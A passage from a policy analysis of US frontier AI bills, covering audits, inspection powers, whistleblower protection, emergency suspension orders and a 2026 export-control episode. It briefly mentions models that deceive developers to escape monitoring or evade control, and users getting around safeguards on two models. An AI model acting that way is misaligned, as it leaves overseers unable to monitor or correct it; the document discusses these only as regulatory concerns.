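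His objection still applies to the law he signed, but lowering the threshold for everyone would be an expensive way to address it. A company's burden depends on the duties attached to each tier as much as on where the tier begins. Incident reporting costs almost nothing for a company that has no incidents, so the requirement could apply at 10²⁵ operations or below with little harm to startups. Audits are expensive and could remain limited to the largest spenders. The July FRONTIER Act already varies its duties by tier, so the cost to small firms is a weak reason for its revenue condition, which exempts a laboratory with $10 billion to spend, or for its rule that thresholds can only go up.

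## Inspection rights, audits and incident reports

Once a law imposes a duty on a company, enforcement depends on whether the authority can learn of a breach. The provisions that make this possible, such as an auditor's right to copy log files, are easy to trade away because voters rarely ask about them and pay more attention to the size of fines.

An inspection right is an authority's legal power to access a company's records, systems and staff without its consent. Few AI bills grant a full inspection right. Most rely on substitutes, mainly audits by private firms and the company's own reports.

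### Seven ways to learn of a breach

The table lists the ways an authority can learn of a breach, ranked by how likely each is to expose a skipped test that the company wants to hide.

| Way of learning | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Resident evaluator, who works inside the company | Skipped tests as they happen; risks from models that only staff use | Whatever staff keep out of sight; faults the evaluator has grown used to |
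| 2. Compelled documents and testimony | Missing test records, internal warnings, the name of whoever decided | Breaches that nobody suspects yet |
| 3. Unannounced inspection | Records before anyone can edit them; everyday security practice | Events between visits |
| 4. Whistleblower | Deliberate concealment | Breaches that no employee objects to or dares to report |
| 5. Licensed assessor, a private body that can lose its government licence | Weak safety plans; gaps between plan and practice | Problems that would cost it the client |
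| 6. Auditor that the company chooses | Missing paperwork; plain departures from the plan | Anything a more lenient competitor would overlook |
| 7. Self-report | Incidents too visible to hide | Skipped tests; incidents the company never looked for |

Unannounced inspection is probably the most important power for regulating a factory, because a manager with a day's warning can put the guard back on a dangerous machine. It matters less for an AI company, because a skipped test leaves a gap in the computer logs that is still there months later. An official who can demand the logs and question the engineer in charge would find the gap without a surprise visit, unless the company forged its records.

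Whistleblowers rank above professional auditors because of evidence from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. These figures exclude undetected frauds and those that auditors deterred, so they probably understate auditors' contribution.

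### What outsiders may see under the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires every large developer to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it follows its own safety plan. Neither company can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. But the same paragraph lets the developer restrict "note-taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and allow the auditor to read them only on the developer's premises.

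Each restriction has a sensible purpose, since a leaked file on how a model helps with biological weapons would be dangerous, but together they make findings hard to prove. An auditor who reads thousands of pages in a locked room and leaves without notes cannot compare those pages with what an engineer says a week later. If the developer disputes the findings in court, the evidence is the auditor's memory and the developer's files. The bill requires the developer to keep the audit report, but not the material it was based on.

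Very large developers, perhaps five companies, must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a federal licence. The rules for IVOs are noticeably better:

- The developer's security restrictions must be reasonable and narrowly tailored.
- The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.
- The report goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same moment as to the developer.
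- Both the developer and the IVO must keep the supporting material for five years.

None of this applies to the ordinary auditor of a large developer. That auditor gives its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

An IVO judges whether the safety plan is good enough, while an auditor only judges whether the developer followed it, so a developer with a weak plan can easily pass an audit. Bullock cites xAI as an example of how little a plan can contain, since the company complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework in general terms. The July bill limits this problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for plans.

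The rules on redaction are inconsistent. One clause gives the Attorney General only a redacted audit report, even on request. Another gives the Under Secretary an unredacted copy whenever a developer redacts part of a publication. The Attorney General may therefore see less than the Under Secretary, even though the Attorney General can sue for a penalty and the Under Secretary cannot. Deleting a few words about redaction from section 4(c)(5) would fix this.

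### Incident reports and the missing power to investigate

Seven weeks of negotiation strengthened the bill's rules on incident reports. All frontier developers, including those in the base tier, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas the June draft allowed 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft's definition of these incidents left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The July text added them.

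The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company that monitors its models badly will learn such facts late or never, and will have less to report than a careful competitor. Outsiders also can't easily establish when the period started. Hugging Face published its account of the July break-in five days before OpenAI did. Whether a report from OpenAI would have been late under the bill depends on what its staff knew and when, which only internal messages could show.

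An incident report can be very short. The bill requires the date, the reason the event counts as an incident and whether it involved internal use, and the Under Secretary can require more by regulation. The bill does not provide for follow-up questions. Incident reports would never reveal a skipped test, because that is not a critical safety incident.

Self-reports become more reliable when a named person is accountable for them. Jayapal's charter proposal would require executives to sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast. US law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency, including in incident reports, but it doesn't generally cover lies to a private auditor. After the Enron scandal, Congress specifically banned company officers from misleading their financial auditors, and an AI bill that relies on private auditors needs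 a similar rule.

The Canary Institute, an AI policy group, has criticised the July bill for granting no investigative authority, meaning no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. The criticism is correct for most of the companies the bill covers. The Under Secretary cannot make a base-tier developer produce a log or make an engineer answer questions. The office can get a large developer's audit report, but not the records behind it.

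The criticism goes too far for very large developers. Section 5(h) of the U.S. House of Representatives text lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or to check an earlier finding. Section 5(n) gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. These powers let officials investigate, but only through a private assessor, and officials cannot compel testimony.

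The bill sets no fine for withholding those materials, because its list of violations that carry a fine leaves out section 5(n). The list does include section 5(k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duty on developers. The drafters may have picked the wrong letter, as the bill has other faulty cross-references. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to hand over the materials, but the developer could refuse without being fined until the court did so. The Attorney General could obtain more through discovery in a lawsuit over some other breach, but would need facts to bring that lawsuit.

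### Corrections that nobody has to make

Under the July bill, an IVO that finds a fault recommends a correction. Within 14 days the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do in response, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes this opinion. If the developer's account later turns out to be wrong, the IVO must file a supplemental report and the process starts again.

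A developer can be fined for missing a step or misleading the Under Secretary, but the list of violations does not include failing to make the correction. A developer could apparently reply that it plans no changes, receive an opinion that its plans are inadequate, forward everything on time and owe no fine. The main exception is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the IVO must refer within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

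Government lawyers would have some arguments against this reading. The developer's reply must describe actions "to implement the corrective actions", so a flat refusal may not count as a reply. Section 3(c)(4) also calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", although the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may refer to corrections by them. Even if the phrase covers developers, the penalty clause lists subsections of the bill and doesn't mention regulations. The most promising way to enforce a correction is through the developer's safety plan. A developer has to comply with any correction it writes into its plan or face a fine of up to $1 million a day, but it can choose not to write one in.

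Bullock found much the same gap in the June draft and reported that Trahan's office had signalled a possible fix. The July text did not clearly close the gap. Trahan's revised bill might, but its full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her summary cannot resolve the question, because the answer depends on which subsections the penalty clause lists. Hashim and colleagues say the revised version has no binding federal safety standards. That makes it less likely that the revision closes the gap, though Congress could require developers to correct specific faults without setting a general standard.

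Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

The drafters may have had a legal reason not to require developers to obey an IVO. Such a duty would let one private company write binding rules for another, and the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress can avoid the problem by having the Under Secretary decide. The IVO would recommend a correction, the developer could object, and the Under Secretary would adopt, change or reject the recommendation. Only an adopted correction would be binding, and a developer that failed to make it would face the usual fine. In *FCC v. Consumers'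 Research* (2025), the Court accepted a private administrator because a federal agency controlled its work. Review by the Under Secretary would also protect developers from an overcautious IVO.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Suppose one auditor asks to see the raw log of every test and another accepts a signed summary. A developer that has skipped a test will hire the second, and a developer that ran every test may do so too, because the audit is cheaper and takes less of its engineers' time. Even if nobody takes a bribe, the strict auditor loses business until it relaxes its methods or leaves the market.

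Bullock expects developers to seek out the most lenient auditors under Illinois's SB 315, which has them pay the auditors they retain. The law requires generally accepted standards and "demonstrated competence", but gives no agency explicit power to define either by regulation. The main deterrent to hiring an auditor who approves everything is therefore the possibility of a later lawsuit. Bullock considers the law well drafted, but doubts that a state government could run a technical auditing programme for companies based elsewhere.

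Anthropic's leaked draft would bring the same problem to the federal level. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, with no licence and no set standards, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The July FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its auditors. The rule does little to stop evaluators and auditors from competing to be lenient, because a developer can still reward leniency with next year's contract.

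The best evidence on how auditors are paid comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where polluting factories had to hire private environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator, covering 473 plants. About half the plants kept the usual system of choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

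Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

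Even if every plant that the auditors reported was over the limit, they caught at most 7 of every 59 violators, so the chance of detection in the deterrence formula is no more than 12 per cent. In the earlier example of the skipped test, it fell to about that level when the sponsor gave up audits altogether. An audit requirement that remains in the law after negotiations can therefore add almost nothing to the chance of detection if the company picks and pays the auditor.

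The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Its findings also apply to some AI audits better than others. A second auditor can check whether a developer ran a test as easily as a technician can repeat a smoke reading, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate. Randomly assigning auditors also makes less difference in a market with five clients and two or three auditors.

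Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary can order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Otherwise, the developer hires its own IVO. The Act relies on licensing to keep IVOs honest. An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report faults, which Illinois auditors lack.

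The bill shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct, so the fear of being sued would be even weaker than it is in Illinois. The threat of losing a licence works only if the Under Secretary is willing to revoke it. If only two IVOs have a licence, officials would hesitate, because revoking one would leave developers with no choice of assessor. The bill does order the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the IVO market is competitive and independent of the AI industry.

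Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition would bring in expertise that the government lacks and could lower prices. But verifiers would compete for business from developers, not from the public, which benefits from strict assessments. Congress could keep the market but have developers pay into a central fund, which the Under Secretary would use to hire verifiers and assign them to developers.

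There may be little time to set up a federal licence for AI auditors. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Those contracts will start before any licence exists, and the firms that win them will probably be the first to apply for one.

### Officials as evaluators

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, the government could do the work faster and more independently than a private system built from scratch. An office with twenty specialists could place four in each laboratory.

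The SAFE AI Act would have resident evaluators test models before companies release them or use them internally, according to Hashim and colleagues. Companies would find it hard to hide a skipped test from the evaluator responsible for running it. Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, described the idea as "an outside set of eyes" in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly proposed on 30 November that independent evaluators work inside companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His proposal is much stronger than the draft Anthropic had circulated weeks earlier, which provided for self-certified evaluators.

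The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear reactors since the late 1970s. They see problems early, but they miss some. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The cavity had grown for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. Long contact can also make inspectors sympathetic to the company, so the Commission limits how long each may stay at one plant. An AI law with resident evaluators would need a similar limit, and probably a ban on taking a job at the company soon afterwards.

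Occasional inspections can also work. California's workplace safety agency picks some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms that had been eligible but not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The study found no effect on the firms' jobs, sales or survival, which is evidence against the claim that inspection drives companies out of business.

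*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018), a later Gujarat study, gives reason for caution. It describes an experiment that increased inspections at randomly chosen plants. Those plants were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation, but their average pollution hardly fell. The regulator already aimed its own visits at the worst polluters, and the extra visits rarely led to costly penalties. The Californian inspectors also had a checklist of familiar hazards, which AI inspectors don't yet have. Inspections that check a definite fact, such as whether a promised test took place, are more likely to succeed than visits to judge safety in general.

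Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documentation and any other information needed to check compliance, and can fine the provider for a false or incomplete answer. If the answer isn't enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can demand access to the model through a programming interface, as well as access to the source code.

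Neither article lets officials enter an office or question an engineer under oath, but this makes little difference when a company has skipped a test. The AI Office can request the results, and the company must either admit that it has none or fabricate them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could not make a developer with $4 billion in revenue respond to the same request.

### Whistleblowers

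Whistleblower protection matters more when a bill loses its audits, as California's SB 53 shows. The legislature dropped the bill's annual audits, which would have begun in 2030. The law still protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The state's Attorney General can also issue investigative subpoenas under a general statute, so one employee's report about a skipped test could lead to a demand for the records, even though nobody checks routinely. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable whistleblower protection.

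Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation. This is true of violations like a skipped test, because employees can use the bill's confidential channel as members of the public, but only to report a critical safety incident. The Under Secretary "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so an employee could take the risk of reporting an incident and have nobody read the report.

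Employees who blow the whistle take a considerable risk. In the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, 82 per cent of the employees named as whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

The June draft's protection for employees who report violations, which was gone by July, would have added little. Bullock points out that it covered only reports of violations of federal law, which state law already protects in California, where most of these employees work. He wanted protection for warnings about serious dangers that break no law. Such dangers are likely in a field with few rules, and an auditor who compares conduct with a written plan would not look for them.

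A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it covers reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law and a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, co-sponsors it, so he evidently doesn't object to the idea. Copying the bill's text into the FRONTIER Act would stop one from passing without the other.

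A right to sue makes such protection more useful because a dismissed employee does not have to wait for an agency to take up the case. Utah's HB 286 would have granted this right. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Secrets, security and warrants

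Companies have good reasons to limit who sees their work. A training method can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Each additional person with access could leak this information or be targeted by spies.

Most inspections don't require access to the weights. Evaluators can test a model on the developer's machines without being able to copy it, and test logs reveal little about how to build a competing model. Federal officials who leak trade secrets already face prison under the Trade Secrets Act, and Congress could extend that rule to private auditors. The July bill also exempts IVO reports from freedom-of-information requests.

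The rule against copying needs a better compromise. A developer could keep a sealed copy of everything an auditor reads and give the government a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Nothing sensitive would leave the building, and a court could later confirm that the evidence had not been changed. Auditors should also be able to take notes and store them on site.

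The US Constitution poses a harder problem because its Fourth Amendment limits government searches, including searches of businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with an Idaho contractor who had turned away a federal workplace inspector who had no warrant, even though a statute allowed such visits. But the Court also made these warrants easy to obtain. An agency doesn't need to suspect a violation if it selected the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, and a judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

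Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard on this ground. Such a search must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit when, where and what officials may inspect. The Court read the exception narrowly in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), when it struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. It had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Other businesses must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they can be punished for refusing it.

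Frontier AI probably isn't a closely regulated industry in this sense. Years of licensing under a law like the MONITOR Act might change that, but if a bill relied on warrantless entry, a court could strike down its inspection right the first time a company refused. Using private auditors doesn't fully avoid the problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules had encouraged them. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would also face a legal challenge. Their access would be easier to defend if the law made testing a condition of releasing a model, as it is for new medicines, and limited the evaluators to what the tests require.

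An inspection clause that follows these cases would give up very little enforcement power. The Under Secretary would subpoena documents and testimony, and the developer would have a few days to ask a judge to narrow the subpoena. Meanwhile, the developer would have to preserve everything the subpoena covers. Officials would ask for consent to visit and get a warrant if the developer refused. A published plan that selects releases at random would supply the neutral criteria that *Barlow's* requires.

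Random checks could also deter violations without any tips. Suppose five developers each make six major releases a year, and officials randomly select ten of the thirty releases and check their test records in full. If a check always exposes a skipped test and the authority wins four cases in five, the probability of a penalty is 1/3 × 0.8, or about 0.27. With the $200 million fine from the earlier example, the expected penalty is about $53 million, just above the $50 million that the developer would gain by skipping the test. If budget cuts reduced the number of checks to five, the expected penalty would fall to about $27 million, making it profitable to skip the test.

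## Approval before release and the power to stop a model

When an inspector finds that a developer didn't test whether a model can help with biological weapons, someone has to decide what happens to the model. A licensing law settles part of the question in advance, because the developer needs an authority's consent to release the model. Under a law that relies on emergency orders, the developer can release the model without consent, and it stays available until an official orders it off the market. The two kinds of law differ most while nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, which can be much of a frontier model's commercial life.

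### Who has to prove what

A developer applying for a licence must supply evidence that its model is safe enough. If the evidence is weak or the official is slow, the model stays off the market, so the developer loses sales and users go without a useful product. To stop a model with an emergency order, officials must supply evidence that it is dangerous. If they have weak evidence or act slowly, the model stays in use and the public bears the risk.

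How much evidence should be enough depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let q be the probability that a model would cause a catastrophe if it went on sale now, H the harm from that catastrophe, and B the value lost by holding back a safe model. Holding the model back has the lower expected cost when

q × H > (1 − q) × B, which is the same as q > B / (B + H)

If a delay costs $200 million and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, waiting is worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about 2 per cent. Nobody can measure a new model's danger that precisely. An honest evaluator might put the probability between 1 and 5 per cent, and the decision would then depend on who bears the burden of proof.

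A developer's lawyers would like the government to prove its case on the balance of probabilities. Under most of the federal texts, the government would then have to show that a material risk probably exists, which is far easier than showing that a catastrophe will probably happen. Even a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough, if it counts as a material risk.

### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

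Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement. An order can be partial, for instance by barring one group of users or requiring a particular safeguard. It can apply to any frontier developer, including a laboratory with no revenue.

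The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
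- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Because the threshold applies to single incidents, a model that carried out a hundred unrelated thefts of $50 million each would not meet it, despite doing $5 billion in damage. But the harm doesn't have to have happened yet. The July break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, but the Secretary could have cited it as evidence of what the same model might do next.

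The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies it to the risk, which makes the term broader than it sounds. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen over the next year arguably presents that risk today. A developer would reply that an emergency power can be used only in an emergency, and a court would have to choose between the two readings.

The procedure has five steps:

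1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. The order lasts 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary, or a hearing officer whom the Secretary chooses, must hold it, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show "adequate evidence" and share the information it relied on.
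3. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with a full written finding. It lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

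The developer can also apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Anyone who defies an order faces fines and possibly prison.

The deadlines in the first three steps can leave the Secretary too little time to issue a final order. The Secretary can issue one only while the provisional order is in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding on that request. If the developer asks on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, five days remain before the provisional order lapses on day 45. If the hearing overruns by a week, the provisional order lapses before the Secretary can issue a final one, and the bill forbids a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. The developer could then put the model back on sale, however strong the evidence against it. Letting a judge extend the provisional order once,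 for perhaps 15 days, would remove this risk with little burden on the developer.

Developers may find the same timetable harsh. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except on a constitutional claim, so a company could lose 45 days of sales before a judge considered the evidence. "Adequate evidence" is also a low standard. Federal contracting rules use the phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is less than proof that something is more likely than not.

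The Supreme Court has accepted orders of this kind in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors halt a dangerous mine before any hearing. But the government had to answer a mine operator's request for temporary relief within five days, and the operator could then go to court. A developer under the FRONTIER Act might wait 30 days for an answer from the official who issued the order. Courts might tolerate that for a technology that takes longer to assess than a mine, but a shorter deadline would be legally safer for the government and fairer to the company.

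### What the Secretary knows, and whom an order binds

The Secretary can act only on a danger that someone has reported. Only very large developers have an assessor that must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The Secretary could also stop another company's model, but no assessor would be required to report a danger.

Large developers must send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries help with dangers that develop slowly, but they give little warning of one that appears the day after a summary is sent. Extending the 72-hour duty to every auditor would add almost no burden, though an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own plan will not see every danger.

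An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. This prevents a company from evading a suspension by renaming the model or distilling it into a new one.

Emergency orders suit models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can cut off access within minutes. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to the developer can stop it from distributing them further, but it cannot recall the copies already downloaded and doesn't bind the people who run them independently. The case for requiring approval in advance is therefore much stronger for models with published weights than for hosted services.

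### How the government stopped a model in June 2026

Even without a statute of this kind, the government has already forced a company to withdraw a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to be covered.

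Bargaining had already weakened the order before it was signed. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump was about to sign a nearly identical version in May but called it off after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it. Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days, which the signed order shortened. In CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks calls the shorter period a "game changer" because laboratories could comply without delaying a release. The signed order also ruled out any mandatory licence.

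Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Researchers had found that users could get around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the licence requirement as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights.

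The restriction formally applied only to foreign nationals, but it covered all of them, including those inside the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. A company with millions of users can't easily check each user's nationality, and Anthropic withdrew both models from the public. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

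The episode showed that existing powers can work fast but come with few safeguards. Commerce can send such a letter without first holding a hearing, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. Nothing required the department to publish its evidence or say what Anthropic had to fix. In August five Democratic senators, including Schiff, called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a statutory framework. They warned that customers who feared sudden interruptions might switch to Chinese models.

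The administration finished its voluntary testing framework that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor will probably treat a request for voluntary testing as an instruction. So the 2 June order, which ruled out licensing, may have resulted in something close to it, without published criteria or a right of appeal.

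### The exclusivity clause

The FRONTIER Act responds to this problem by making the procedure in section 8 the only way for any federal agency or officer, including the President, to restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other federal restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue to block it.

This is a substantial concession to developers, and a reasonable one if section 8 works. It would replace an unexplained letter with a written finding, a hearing, notice to Congress within three days and, eventually, review by a judge. But everything would depend on one official, the Secretary of Commerce. If the Secretary were unwilling to act, perhaps because of ties to the industry, the President could appoint a replacement but could not use another agency's powers instead.

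The clause also covers only actions taken, wholly or in substantial part, because of an *imminent catastrophic* risk. Officials would have to follow section 8 if they believed that Fable 5 could cause $2 billion in damage, but could still send an export-control letter with no hearing if they believed it could cause $200 million. They would therefore have a reason to understate the larger danger. A court could examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but only after the model had gone off the market. Congress could close this loophole by extending the clause to every restriction based on what a model can do, with a simpler procedure for lesser dangers.

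The clause would even weaken the shutdown orders that the Department of Homeland Security could issue under the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act would bar courts from reading any other law as allowing such an order unless that law expressly refers to section 8. If Congress passed both bills without adding that reference, a developer would have a good argument for ignoring a shutdown order from Homeland Security.

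### Persuading a court first

Anthropic's leaked draft would involve a judge from the start of the process. The Commerce Department could not issue an order itself and would have to petition a federal court, making a detailed case that the model presents a foreseeable and imminent risk, with the same figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Stanciuc adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

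The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is whether the model stays on the market during the dispute. It is off the market until the dispute ends under section 8, but remains available under Anthropic's draft. The words "without deference" matter less than critics suggest on questions of law, because federal judges have interpreted statutes independently since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). They matter a great deal on questions of fact, such as whether a test result shows that a model can help build a weapon, because a judge with no technical staff would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's.

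Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He points out that the court must weigh the harm from blocking a model but is not told to weigh the harm from leaving it available. This may be partly a drafting problem, since a court would weigh these harms only after finding a risk of catastrophe and would be unlikely to ignore that risk. Still, mentioning only the harm from blocking could lead a judge to give it more weight.

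Calvin's second criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, a restriction the July FRONTIER Act does not contain. Today someone can ask a state court for an injunction under general law. The draft would close that route and make the federal one difficult, so a dangerous release could become legally harder to stop than if Congress passed nothing.

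Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would deal with some of the other issues, without promising to let Commerce act before a court does.

The case for the draft's approach rests largely on what happened in June. Hashim, who thinks the bill is far too weak, describes it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. An administration that could shut down a product worth billions could use that power to threaten a company whose politics it disliked, or to help a competitor. Requiring a judge to approve the order in advance makes this much harder. The requirement may also improve the government's evidence, because officials who expect cross-examination prepare better.

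However, a court case may take longer than an emergency allows, and some of the evidence would be classified or would explain how to misuse the model. Wrongly shutting down a company for a few weeks is also a smaller error than failing to stop a model that then kills people, because Congress could provide compensation for the company's lost money but nothing can make up for the deaths.

Existing American law contains both approaches. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must ask a federal court to act against an imminently hazardous product. The Food and Drug Administration can order the maker of a dangerous medical device to stop distributing it immediately, but must offer a hearing within 10 days. Frontier AI seems closer to the second case, because the harm could be large and fast. A good compromise would let the Secretary act at once but require the government to justify the order before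 a judge within perhaps seven days. That would protect a company from a politically motivated order better than section 8 does, without leaving a dangerous model available during litigation.

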